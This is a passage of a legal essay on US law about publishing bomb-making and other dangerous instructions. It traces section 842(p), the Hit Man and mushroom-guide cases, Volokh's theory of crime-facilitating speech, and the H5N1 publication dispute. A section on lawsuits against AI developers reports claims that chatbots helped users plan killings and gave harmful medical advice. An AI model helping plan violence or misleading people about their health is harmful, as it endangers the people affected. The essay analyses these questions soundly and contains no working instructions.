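All three groups wanted to protect general publication. None argued that a person may coach someone he knows is planning a bombing, and the ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology thought existing law was enough to deal with such help.

### Four years in Congress

The Senate added Feinstein's amendment to an antiterrorism bill by a unanimous voice vote in June 1995. In April 1996 a conference committee, where the House and Senate settle their differences, replaced it with an order for the attorney general to study the subject. Senator Joseph Biden of Delaware, who was working with Feinstein, tried to send the bill back to have the amendment restored and lost 51 to 48.

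That summer the Senate passed the amendment again, as part of its *Department of Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1997*. The amendment applied to anyone who taught or distributed information on making explosives "if the person intends or knows" that the information will be used for a crime. A conference committee removed the amendment a second time.

The Justice Department delivered its study in April 1997, and the two senators rewrote the amendment to follow its advice. The Senate passed the new version 94 to 0 on June 19, after the debate recorded in the U.S. Senate's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). Biden said he agreed "to a point" with people who thought the First Amendment protected bomb-making instructions. A third conference committee then removed the amendment. In 1998 its supporters attached it to a private bill, meaning one that benefits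 a named party, in this case the Kerr-McGee Corporation. That bill did not become law, so in 1999 they attached the amendment to its successor. According to the Congressional Research Service, the successor bill passed both houses with little comment, and President Bill Clinton signed it.

Much of the senators' evidence concerned children. Feinstein cited federal figures showing that 15 juveniles died and 366 were injured while making explosive devices between 1992 and 1995. She blamed the internet for most of this without showing the connection. Her amendment could do little about such accidents, because a person who posts a recipe to show off and a boy who tries it at home usually have no violent crime in mind.

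### What the Justice Department found

The U.S. Department of Justice (1997) divided the study among its own lawyers and agents from the FBI and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF). Some looked for instructions in libraries and online, investigators went through their case files, and lawyers worked out what existing law covered and what the Constitution would allow.

A quick look through the Library of Congress turned up at least 50 publications substantially devoted to making bombs and other weapons, and a single website listed more than 110 texts. Some books written for legitimate purposes, such as road building, mining and clearing farmland, were equally useful. One man in Kansas admitted copying a bomb from a Reader's Digest article about the hunt for a murderer. The department decided it could safely print titles and excerpts in its own report because criminals could already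 find the material easily.

Investigators had more trouble showing what difference the manuals made. ATF reported that, between 1985 and June 1996, investigators of at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings recovered bomb-making literature that the suspects had got from the internet. The department did not compare this with the total number of bombings. It admitted that finding a manual in a suspect's home is only circumstantial evidence that he used it. Bombing incidents rose almost fourfold from 1984 to 1994, but the department had "no empirical data" on how much of the rise, if any, came from easier access to instructions.

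Some of the individual cases are more convincing than the totals. Three people in Oklahoma followed a manual while preparing an attack on a civil-rights organization. Four members of a Minnesota anti-tax group used a mail-order pamphlet to learn how to make ricin, a poison from castor beans. The FBI arrested them while they were considering which officials to attack, and courts convicted all four of possessing a biological weapon. So published instructions helped people who wanted to kill, including with a toxin, though nobody knows how many would have given up without a manual.

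### Why the department wanted different words

Haines was partly right that existing laws covered bomb-making instruction. A person who explains bomb-making to fellow conspirators is guilty of conspiracy, and a person who deliberately helps a bomber is guilty of aiding and abetting if the bombing takes place. But conspiracy requires an agreement, and a shopkeeper who sells a manual to a man he knows to be a bomber, without caring what happens next, has not agreed to anything. Aiding and abetting requires that someone commit the crime and that the helper want it to succeed. Since 1968 a separate law had prohibited teaching the use of explosives for a "civil disorder", but that term covered only violence by groups of three or more people.

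The department therefore supported a new law. But it objected to the phrase in Feinstein's original amendment about a person who "knows" that someone will use the information for a crime, because courts could read the phrase in two ways, both of them bad.

Any publisher of a popular book on explosives knows that some reader will probably misuse it, so on the broad reading the law would apply to encyclopedias and army manuals. The department thought the First Amendment would not allow that. It cited Supreme Court decisions that let the government punish publication of true, lawfully obtained information only to serve an interest "of the highest order". Preventing bombings is such an interest, but banning one manual does not serve it while equivalent books remain in libraries. Under this reasoning, the government has more power to restrict information that is not already public.

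On the narrow reading, to "know" that something will happen is to be practically certain of it. Biden had wanted the law to cover a person who supplies instructions to someone who says he wants them for a crime. Even that supplier could argue that he was never certain the crime would be carried out, especially if the police prevented it.

The solution was to require that the teacher know what the pupil intends at the time, rather than what the pupil will later do. The department thought it would be enough for the teacher to be aware of a "high probability" that the pupil intended a crime. It also considered punishing anyone with "reasonable cause to believe" that a pupil would commit a crime, but warned that publishers might then hold back a book because a few suspicious people were likely to read it.

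The department was confident that Congress could punish someone who teaches a particular person in order to help him commit a crime. It answered Berman's point about imminence by arguing that a person who explains in October how to cheat on a tax return due in April has still helped with the fraud. It called the question "far from certain" when the teacher merely knows of a pupil's plan, but thought a carefully worded law would survive.

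### The two offenses

Congress adopted most of this advice. The statute applies to anyone who teaches or demonstrates how to make or use an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, or who distributes information about making or using one. That person commits a crime in either of two situations:

- He intends that someone use the teaching or information for a federal crime of violence. He need not know who.
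- He gives it to a person while knowing that this person intends to use it for a federal crime of violence.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. In both situations, a person can be guilty even if no bombing takes place and the information is already public. The department had proposed that the law also cover help with some state crimes, but Congress limited it to federal crimes of violence, which broadly means crimes involving physical force against people or property.

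The law's definition of "weapon of mass destruction" includes weapons that use toxic chemicals, germs, biological toxins or dangerous radiation. Someone who teaches a would-be poisoner to make nerve gas can therefore face the same charge as someone who teaches a bomber to make a bomb. The Congressional Research Service notes that "any person" includes companies, so the law could apply to an AI developer if a court accepted that a company can "know" what a user intends.

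Congress made both offenses depend on the speaker's state of mind, which protects teachers, engineers and reporters. But neither covers a chemist who posts a poison-gas manual without wanting anyone to use it. The department recognized that such a manual may be just as dangerous as an identical one from a terrorist.

### A bookseller

Suppose a shop sells a manual on explosives for quarrying. The owner can guess that some customer will eventually misuse it, but he commits no crime by selling it, because he doesn't intend the misuse or know of anyone's plan. If a man at the counter says he wants the book to blow up a courthouse, the owner must refuse him, but he can still sell it to other customers. The department thought this rule was much easier to defend than one based on the general risk of misuse, which a publisher could obey only by not publishing the book.

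It makes no difference that the would-be bomber could find the same book in a library. In the department's example, an architecture professor may show a class a bank's floor plan, but someone who gives the plan to a gang to help them rob the bank can be guilty of the robbery, even if he copied it from a textbook.

### A website open to everyone

Someone who writes a public web page normally does not know who is reading it or what any reader is planning, so prosecutors have to prove that the writer wanted readers to commit violence. If two people posted the same text and only one had that purpose, only that person would be guilty.

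During the 1997 debate, Senator Robert Bennett of Utah asked about opponents of fur farming who had posted instructions for bombing a farm and advised readers to make sure no animals or people were inside. Feinstein believed that her amendment would cover them if they knew of the criminal purpose. That seems right, since the purpose of a page on how to bomb fur farms is obvious. The First Amendment may protect the call to attack fur farms, but the department said prosecutors could use such a call as evidence of why the author supplied the instructions. Most pages about explosives contain less evidence of intent. Publishers of such manuals say they write for novelists, police officers and curious readers, a defense central to the lawsuit over the murder manual *Hit Man*.

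An early defendant was Sherman Austin, a young anarchist in California whose website hosted another teenager's guide, which included bomb-making instructions. He pleaded guilty, and in 2003 a judge sentenced him to a year in prison. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide what Austin wanted his readers to do.

Rodney Coronado, an animal-rights activist who had served a prison sentence over an arson attack at Michigan State University, fought his prosecution harder. On August 1, 2003, he gave a public lecture in San Diego, a day after an arson attack there had caused about $50 million in damage. By Coronado's account, someone in the audience asked what device he had used in Michigan. The government said she asked how to make a bomb "for an action". Coronado picked up a juice container from the food table and described how he had made the device.

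Prosecutors charged Coronado with teaching people to make a destructive device with the intent that someone commit arson. The ACLU's San Diego branch took part as a friend of the court. Judge Miller (2006), in *U.S. v. Coronado*, refused to dismiss the charge, ruling that the law was not substantially too broad because it targeted people who teach with a criminal purpose. But he would not decide before trial whether applying the law to Coronado's lecture was constitutional. The jury could not agree on a verdict in 2007. Coronado then pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day.

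Which version of the question was asked matters a great deal. A man describing his own past crime is telling a story, even if it is useful to an arsonist, but he is giving instructions if he is answering someone who wants to carry out an attack. The words of his answer could be the same in both cases, which may help explain why twelve jurors could not agree.

In May 2026 federal prosecutors announced a case against Jordan Derrick, who they say posted publicly available, step-by-step videos on making explosives. According to *Sweet Springs, Missouri Man Indicted for Engaging in Business of Manufacturing Explosives*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, the man who attacked New Orleans on January 1, 2025, downloaded the videos and built bombs consistent with them. The bombs did not go off. Derrick also faces charges of making explosives without a license and possessing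 illegal devices, and nothing has been proved against him. The New Orleans attack may show that the videos were dangerous, but if the government relies on Derrick's purpose, prosecutors would still have to show that he wanted viewers to commit violence.

### A tutor who knows his pupil's plan

Christopher Arthur of North Carolina sold military-style manuals, including one on improvised explosives. In June 2020 one of his customers was involved in a fatal incident, and the FBI found 14 live pipe bombs matching those in the manuals at the man's home. Prosecutors charged Arthur under section 842(p) for a private lesson, not for the manuals.

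An FBI informant had asked Arthur for training. He said that federal agents had been to his house and would probably return, and that he wanted to be ready. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house with explosives and other weapons. A jury convicted Arthur, and the judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, 20 for the lesson and five for illegal weapons.

Arthur argued that the second offense, which requires only knowledge of a pupil's plan, would punish so much innocent speech by other people that courts should strike it down. He did not claim that the First Amendment protected his own lesson. A federal appeals court rejected his argument by two votes to one in December 2025. Judge Agee (2025), in *United States of America v. Christopher Clark Arthur*, wrote for the majority that such teaching is speech integral to criminal conduct, much like handing over the explosives.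 He added that the teacher must know of the plan at the time of the lesson, so an author who sends a bomb-making book to ten people does not break this part of the law if one of them later says that he plans to use it.

The majority reasoned that without Arthur's lesson the informant could not have committed his supposed crime. This is hard to reconcile with the department's 1997 finding that anyone could get such instructions. The department's floor-plan example offers a better justification, because it treats knowingly helping a particular criminal as wrong even when he could get the same help elsewhere.

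Judge Roger Gregory dissented. The law covers any information "pertaining to" explosives, even in part, and his court had already held that gasoline counts as an explosive. He imagined a physics professor who receives a threatening letter from someone planning to attend a lecture on combustion. The professor has no wish to help, but might cancel the lecture to avoid prosecution. Gregory thought a law based on the speaker's own purpose caused much less fear of prosecution, since speakers know their own intentions but can only guess at their listeners'. He also pointed out that the recognized examples of speech integral to crime, such as solicitation and conspiracy, require the speaker to intend the crime.

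His professor is probably safe, since a letter from one stranger is weak proof that the professor knew what an audience member was planning. But juries may treat a person who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if he knew it, so a cautious speaker has some reason to worry. Prosecutors have rarely used the provision. Arthur's lawyer acknowledged that his case seemed to be one of the first prosecutions under it in 26 years, which suggests that the provision has done little to silence professors or stop bombers.

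In January 2026 the same court threw out convictions in a case that involved no practical instruction. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Ali Al-Timimi, an Islamic lecturer in Virginia, had urged followers to get combat training and help defend Afghanistan. A jury convicted him in 2005 of crimes including soliciting others to wage war on the United States. Judge Wynn (2026) wrote for a unanimous panel that the First Amendment protected Al-Timimi's words because he had neither urged a concrete criminal plan nor given practical help with a particular crime.

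### The British alternative

In Britain, readers can also be prosecuted. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism, and since 2019 viewing it online can be enough. The maximum sentence is 15 years. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant planned or supported terrorism. Defendants can escape conviction if they had a reasonable excuse, which includes journalism and academic research. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that a mentally ill prisoner had no reasonable excuse for collecting such material, which he said he did to provoke his guards.

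A British prosecutor can therefore prosecute someone for downloading a bomb manual without proving why he wanted it. Section 842(p) does not make it a crime to read or keep a manual, even for someone who plans to use it.

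## When publishers answer for instructions used in a crime

Section 842(p) lets the government prosecute people who teach bomb-making for a criminal purpose. Victims can also sue the publisher of instructions that a criminal followed, without a prosecutor or a special statute. A large damages award can silence a publisher as effectively as a fine, so the First Amendment limits these lawsuits too.

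### The *Hit Man* case

On the night of March 3, 1993, James Perry killed three people at a house in Maryland: Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor, who was quadriplegic, and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry. Trevor had received $2 million in a settlement over the injuries that disabled him, and the money would go to his father if Trevor and Mildred died.

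A year earlier Perry had ordered two books by mail from Paladin Enterprises, a Colorado publisher. One was *Hit Man: A Technical Manual for Independent Contractors*, a 130-page guide to finding a client, killing the victim and avoiding arrest. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc*, Judge Luttig (1997) listed more than a dozen ways Perry had followed the book's advice. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

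To get an early ruling on the First Amendment, Paladin conceded, for that stage of the case only, that it had aimed its marketing at criminals, that it "intended and had knowledge" that they would use the book to commit murder for hire, and that it had assisted Perry. It could still dispute all of this at a trial. The families conceded in return that Paladin, which had sold about 13,000 copies, also sold to novelists, police officers, criminologists and people who merely fantasized about crime. Both sides accepted that Paladin had known nothing of Perry's plan.

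The concessions made sense if *Brandenburg* protects instructions whatever the publisher's motive, because Paladin's intent would then be irrelevant. In 1996 the trial judge agreed that *Brandenburg* gives this protection. He called the book reprehensible but ruled for Paladin because the book taught murder without inciting anyone to commit it.

In November 1997 a unanimous three-judge panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later upheld Christopher Arthur's conviction, reversed that decision. Judge Luttig wrote that *Brandenburg* protects "mere abstract teaching" of the moral case for violence but not instruction in its methods. He relied on the cases about tax fraud and drug recipes, and on the Justice Department's 1997 study, which the parties had filed. The court held that the First Amendment does not bar a lawsuit for aiding and abetting, at least when the publisher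 has the specific purpose of helping someone commit the crime and does more than advocate it in the abstract.

Luttig accepted that a publisher with a large general audience should perhaps not be liable just because it knew, or could have foreseen, that someone would misuse the information. But he refused to protect publishers that deliberately help criminals. Otherwise, he wrote, a person could publish plans for "poisoning a city's water supply", admit that he wanted to help poisoners, and face no penalty.

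Many major television networks, newspapers and publishers supported Paladin. They warned that if the suit went ahead, "music, video, books, even newspaper articles" would be exposed to similar claims. Three ACLU affiliates joined a separate brief with the Thomas Jefferson Center, a free-speech group in Virginia. The affiliates opposed liability even though the court had to assume that Paladin wanted to help murderers, so they went further than the ACLU had in the hydrogen-bomb case.

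Luttig found the media's position "breathtaking" and called the case "unique in the law". He answered that a filmmaker whose movie inspires a copycat killing does not intend the killing, that news reporting could "never" justify a claim like this one, and that publishers of manuals on lawful activities would almost always win.

### How far the ruling reaches

The Supreme Court declined to hear Paladin's appeal in April 1998. IBPA's *First Amendment Takes a Hit in Paladin Press Case* recounts that as the trial approached, the publisher's insurer decided not to risk a jury. Paladin settled and withdrew the book, so no jury decided whether it had intended to help murderers. The appeals court's ruling binds federal courts only in Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas.

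A publisher that conceded nothing could still face a trial over a similar book. Lawyers who think the decision is narrow point to the concessions, which no publisher is likely to repeat. But Luttig also wrote that, even without them, a jury could have inferred the intent from the book's description of itself as "an instruction book on murder", its encouragement of killing, its advertising and its lack of any believable lawful use. He thought a jury could treat the catalogue's "For academic study only!" as sarcasm.

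That alternative reasoning is open to question. Eugene Volokh argued in *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, a 2005 article in the Stanford Law Review, that Paladin probably wanted only to make money and would have preferred that no reader kill anyone, if only to avoid legal trouble. A company can know that some of its customers are criminals without wanting them to commit crimes. Most of the evidence Luttig listed seems consistent with a publisher that sold the thrill of a forbidden book to people who would never hurt anyone.

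### The mushroom guide

In 1991 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had ruled for G.P. Putnam's Sons, the publisher of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. Two readers had relied on the book to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both nearly died and needed liver transplants. They said the book was wrong about the most deadly species. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British company and had neither written nor edited the text.

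Judge Sneed (1991), in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, rejected the readers' claim under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care. He held that this law covers tangible things, which may include a book's paper and print but not its ideas. The readers suggested limiting such liability to instructions for dangerous activities, but Sneed did not think courts could draw that line reliably.

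He also rejected their negligence claim, which required them to show that Putnam had a legal duty to take care. He held that publishers have no duty to check whether their books are accurate. He also held that Putnam did not have to print a warning, because it could not have known what to warn about without checking the book.

The readers' better argument was that courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was like a book about how to use a compass. He added that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might also count as a product.

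Paladin lost its First Amendment defense over accurate information, although Putnam had won after selling false information to readers who trusted it. The main difference is the publisher's purpose. Nobody suggested that Putnam wanted its readers to be poisoned, and the claims against it required proof of carelessness at most. The families in *Rice* accused Paladin of deliberately helping a killer. They had also sued for negligence and strict liability, but Luttig left those claims to the trial court, which never ruled on them because the case settled.

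The chemist who posts an accurate poison-gas manual without wanting anyone to use it is not exactly like either publisher. Sneed's reasoning suggests that the chemist owes readers no duty of care, and Luttig doubted that foreseeing misuse would be enough for liability. Both decisions therefore favor the chemist, though neither judge was considering a weapon that could kill thousands.

### Why Volokh rejects intent as the test

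Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, wanted one rule for all crime-facilitating speech. His category covers speech that helps someone commit a crime or get away with one (Stanford CIS, 2004). A newspaper can do this by naming a witness, a novelist by describing a clever murder, and a researcher by reporting a flaw in a computer system. Volokh feared that if judges wrote a rule with only *Hit Man* in mind, they would later have to apply it to these people as well.

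Most of this speech also has lawful uses, and someone who publishes to the public cannot choose the readers. Volokh compared publishers to sellers of alcohol. A shopkeeper who knowingly sells beer to a minor breaks the law, but a brewer who supplies shops in a college town does not, even though he can be sure minors will drink some of it. Like the Justice Department, Volokh thought a publisher should not normally be liable just for knowing that some reader will misuse a book.

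Volokh also disagreed with Judge Warren's view that the public can debate policy without technical details. Suppose a critic says a plan for tracing guns will fail because criminals can easily defeat it. Few people will believe him if the law forbids him to explain how. Ordinary readers may not understand the explanation, but experts can check it and tell them whether it is right.

The Justice Department and the *Rice* court thought that a test of the publisher's purpose would protect innocent publishers. Volokh had several objections, the first being that the test would reach few publishers. After the prosecution of Sherman Austin, a Republican computer scientist named David Touretzky copied the bomb-making guide from Austin's website to his own website. He despised Austin's anarchism, but he wanted people to be able to judge the law for themselves. Touretzky could lawfully offer the same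 text that Austin went to prison for publishing, because Touretzky did not want anyone to use it.

Another objection is that juries have to guess at a speaker's purpose, and his politics are often the best evidence they have. Volokh imagined a biochemist who writes about how people make an illegal drug and also believes the drug should be legal. If he publishes both the technical article and his opinion, prosecutors can use the opinion to argue that he wrote the article to help drug makers, so a cautious scientist would keep quiet about one or the other. Volokh also thought Luttig was wrong to promise that news reporters were safe, because a jury could infer a reporter's purpose from opinions he had already published.

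Volokh also argued that a person's purpose in publishing something changes neither its harm nor its value. Two reporters might reveal the same secret subpoena for library records, one regretting that this could help a suspect and the other privately hoping that it will. He accepted that the second reporter is more blameworthy, but he didn't trust juries to tell the two apart.

*Brandenburg*'s incitement test also requires intent, but Volokh thought it protects speakers mainly because the lawbreaking must be imminent. Like the Justice Department, he saw little reason to require imminence for instructions.

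Judge Gregory said in the Arthur case that speakers at least know their own intentions, but this doesn't address Volokh's worry that the jury does not know them.

### When Volokh would allow restriction

Volokh would let the government restrict speech that substantially helps criminals in three situations:

- The speaker is addressing a few people and knows that they are likely to use the information for a crime. He was confident about this one.
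- The information has almost no lawful use, like a list of other people's passwords. He was less sure here, because courts might wrongly put useful speech in this group.
- The information could help cause extraordinarily severe harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack. He supported this tentatively as well.

Arthur's lesson falls under the first. *Hit Man* probably falls under none of them, since Volokh thought most of its readers were curious or wanted vicarious thrills, and he counted entertainment as a lawful use. The Horn and Saunders families would probably have lost under his test.

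Volokh would apply the same rule to lawsuits as to prosecutions. A publisher that has to pay for all the harm its information causes, but earns only a small part of the value of the good it does, will publish too little. A student with no money has hardly any reason to fear being sued. The lawsuit over *Hit Man* made the book easier to get, because after Paladin withdrew it, other people posted the text online for free. Volokh found eight copies with two quick searches.

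### The exception for mass death

Volokh thought that a free society must accept a slightly higher risk of ordinary murder to protect free speech. But he doubted that First Amendment rules, which judges developed for ordinary dangers, could settle what to do about information that might help terrorists start a smallpox epidemic. He would limit his exception to harms on the scale of "tens of thousands of deaths in one incident".

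Within that limit, the exception is very broad. It would apply to scientists who had never worked for the government or promised to keep anything secret, whether or not they wanted to help an attacker. Some research might become legal only for people with official permission, who could share their results only with others who had it. That would extend something like the "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons to parts of biology.

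Volokh admitted that this would have drawbacks. The public would find it harder to debate whether certain laboratory equipment should be on sale or whether the country's defenses were adequate. Secrecy might even hinder scientists working on defenses more than it hindered attackers. He gave the example of a 2001 paper on a mouse virus that a vaccine could not stop. The paper warned governments about a real danger but also increased it.

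He supported the exception partly because he expected judges to allow such restrictions anyway, as Warren had done in 1979, and he wanted them to say openly that the scale of the harm was the reason. If they said instead that instructions are conduct rather than speech, or that scientific speech deserves less protection than political speech, later courts could use the same reasoning to restrict much less dangerous publications.

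Volokh himself supplied much of the argument against a rule based on severity. He thought that if restrictions were allowed wherever the crime was merely serious, courts would not be able to keep them from expanding. A judge who had upheld a ban on bomb-making instructions would find it hard to strike down a ban on drug recipes, since many people think drugs are just as deadly. Courts might then allow bans on information about breaking into banks, and later on tips for evading taxes. He believed that a threshold of tens of thousands of deaths would be safer because such cases are so far outside normal experience.

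The high death threshold helps, but the exception's boundary is still unclear. A judge would have to estimate the deaths from an attack that nobody has carried out, and the same laboratory method could be a step toward a poisoning or an epidemic. Volokh wasn't sure whether an article on weak security at nuclear power plants would qualify. Chemical weapons are even harder to classify, because he named only nuclear and biological weapons, and the 1995 nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo subway killed about a dozen people. If judges go by the deaths such attacks have caused, the exception excludes most chemical weapons, but if they go by the worst that could happen, it might cover a great deal of ordinary chemistry.

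Another problem is that Volokh would not ask courts how likely an attack was, because he thought this too hard to estimate. The same omission was the main fault in Warren's reasoning about the hydrogen bomb. Volokh's version is better because it covers only speech that substantially helps the criminal. This excludes obvious facts and might exclude facts that are easy to find elsewhere. He doubted that the *Progressive* article had seriously endangered anyone. But a judge could still suppress a new and useful discovery without asking whether anyone was able and willing to misuse it.

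Volokh proposed new exceptions to the First Amendment, but *Chiles* shows that the Supreme Court has become more reluctant to recognize them. A government today would probably do better to defend a narrow ban under strict scrutiny, using his point about scale to show how strong its interest is.

### Lawsuits over chatbot answers

*How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026), an article for the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker that had counted nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers by August 2026. Some resemble *Winter*. A Florida pastor, for example, says inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). Others are closer to *Rice*, because the plaintiffs say a chatbot helped a user plan a killing.

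Tone argues that courts should treat general information from a chatbot like a book or a stranger's advice. The article also argues that developers facing broad liability would block whole subjects because they cannot check every answer in advance. It relies on decisions about older media, in which courts rejected suits that blamed the game Dungeons & Dragons for a suicide and video games for the Columbine school shooting. When a family suing Netflix over a drama about suicide tried to avoid such decisions by blaming the company's recommendation algorithm, the judge answered that "without the content, there would be no claim."

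These comparisons have weak points. Putnam won partly because a publisher does not have to check what an author has written, but no outside author writes a chatbot's answers. Sneed's remark about software also helps plaintiffs, though it was only an aside and Tone does not discuss it. Unlike a book, a chatbot replies to a particular person, who may already have described a crime he is planning.

Tone accepts that claims are stronger when a chatbot coaches someone through a specific crime, but a claim like the one in *Rice* would still be hard to win. Arthur's pupil told him how he planned to use the lesson, whereas a company with a billion users usually doesn't know what any one of them intends. The Supreme Court has also rejected a suit accusing Twitter of aiding terrorists who used its site, because the families mostly complained about what the company had failed to do.

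OpenAI has made a similar argument about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told a federal court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported that a victim's widow, who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company.

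OpenAI knew more about Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. It had banned her account the previous June after she repeatedly described gun violence, and employees discussed calling the police but did not, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). Victims and their families are suing OpenAI for negligence and aiding and abetting. OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The ban is evidence that the company recognized a danger, but the refusals make it harder to argue that OpenAI meant to help her. In early December Judge Jacqueline Corley refused to keep most of the conversations secret, but she did not decide whether OpenAI is liable.

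An earlier ruling did address the distinction Sneed drew between products and ideas. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in 2025 let product-liability claims proceed insofar as they concerned a chatbot app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to weapons assistance. A plaintiff could call a missing safeguard a design defect, while the developer could argue, as the Netflix judge reasoned, that there would be no claim without the content.

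## The dispute over publishing the H5N1 bird-flu experiments

Volokh wanted his exception for mass death to cover scientists whose discoveries could help someone start an epidemic. Six years after his article, two teams of flu researchers were in a similar position. They had made a deadly bird-flu virus spread between ferrets. The American government, which had funded the work, asked the researchers and their journals to leave out the methods but never ordered them to. It withdrew the request in the spring of 2012.

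### Two experiments with ferrets

The H5N1 strain of influenza began infecting people in China in 1997. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013). Doctors may have missed milder cases, so the real death rate could be lower. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, because it does not pass easily between people. Nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so, and the answer affected how much governments should spend preparing for it.

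The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid several teams to find out. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led another at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. Working independently, these two teams produced versions of H5N1 that traveled through the air between ferrets in separate cages. Flu researchers use ferrets because they respond to the disease much as people do, though a ferret experiment cannot prove what a virus would do in humans.

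The viruses turned out to be less frightening than the first reports suggested. Kawaoka's did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Fouchier's spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused milder illness. Kawaoka sent his paper to Nature, a British journal, and Fouchier sent his to Science, an American one, so no single country controlled both the authors and the publishers.

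### The board's request

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) is a panel of experts that advises the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the NIH. After anthrax letters killed five people in 2001, some people wanted limits on publishing research that terrorists could use. Scientific societies feared censorship and pressed for scientists to regulate themselves with an advisory board's help. In response, the government created the NSABB in 2004.

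The board could review a project only when HHS asked. Its chair, Paul Keim, said in Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire* (2012) that HHS had sent it just six papers. Two described the reconstruction of the 1918 pandemic flu virus, and the board had asked only that they state the public-health benefits more clearly.

In October 2011 the board read the H5N1 papers and decided that publishing them in full would do more harm than good. On December 20 it recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but omit "the methodological and other details that could enable replication" by people who wanted to do harm. HHS adopted the recommendation and sent it to the authors and editors.

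The request came late because the NIH had not realized that the results could be dangerous until the teams submitted their papers. Fouchier had already described his work at a conference in Malta. HHS had no authority over Science or Nature, and had once before failed to talk a journal out of publishing a paper. Both journals held the H5N1 papers voluntarily, but their editors would not commit to the cuts until the government explained how genuine researchers could get the missing details.

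In *The Limits of Government Regulation of Science*, published in Science while the journal was still holding Fouchier's paper, Kraemer and Gostin (2012) argued that the board's request did not violate the First Amendment. They thought a law forcing the journals to cut the papers would usually have been an unconstitutional prior restraint unless the government could show a compelling interest. They said courts should ask whether the information poses a genuine security risk and whether the restraint is the least restrictive way to deal with it. They considered the government's power clearest when it has properly classified the research. They thought grant conditions requiring scientists to submit unclassified papers for government review before publication were arguably unconstitutional.

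Their distinction between asking and forcing is sound, but it can be hard to apply when the government also funds the scientist. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech for them. A threat to cancel Kawaoka's grants might have counted as coercion, but nothing in the Congressional Research Service's account suggests that officials made one.

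### The plan to share details with vetted scientists

The board asked the government to build a secure system for giving the methods to scientists and health officials with a legitimate need, and HHS began work on one.

A system for sharing the restricted findings would have needed someone to decide what to restrict and who could see it, store the material, and punish people who passed it on. It would also have had to work across borders. John Steinbruner, a security expert at the University of Maryland, had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need a way to share such information with vetted users. He told the board so, to no effect. Keim said that working out how to distribute the details was "not our job".

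Under a WHO agreement, countries supply samples of flu viruses and expect to share in the benefits of the research. Some might have seen secret results as a breach of that agreement and stopped sending samples, which would have made a pandemic harder to spot. HHS finally decided that controlled access was not feasible for these two papers.

The Congressional Research Service thought enough money might solve the problems, since the government already vets scientists who handle certain dangerous pathogens. Proposals to restrict access to biological data that people could use to train AI models raise many of the same questions. In 2012, however, the board and the editors could not use the compromise they had been counting on because no system existed. If the journals cut the methods, vaccine researchers would lose access to them too.

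### The pause in research and the second vote

In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced that they would pause work on making H5N1 more transmissible so that governments and scientists could discuss the research. HHS said that federal agencies would also observe the pause, which lasted a year.

Some experts compared the flu researchers' pause with one in the 1970s, when biologists stopped some work on recombinant DNA and then agreed on safety precautions at a meeting in Asilomar, California. The NIH built its safety rules on that agreement, and in August 2026 NIH (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy covering all biohazards. The flu researchers reached no comparable agreement before they resumed work.

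In February 2012 the WHO brought together a small group of public-health and flu experts, who concluded that the benefits of full publication outweighed the risks. They wanted a plan for explaining the research and its safety measures to the public first. The group was well informed about the papers' value to flu research but less qualified to judge how likely a terrorist was to use them.

The NIH then asked the authors for revised manuscripts and sent these to the board, which met on March 29 and 30, according to a National Academies workshop summary. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's revised paper. Kawaoka's virus had not killed any ferrets, which may be why the vote on his paper was unanimous.

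The board said it had changed its mind because of new information in the revised manuscripts, unpublished data on the disease's spread, and a classified security briefing. The majority concluded that the findings would not immediately threaten public health or national security and might help monitor wild viruses. The board also considered how withholding the papers would affect pandemic preparations and foreign relations, but it did not say how much weight it gave each factor.

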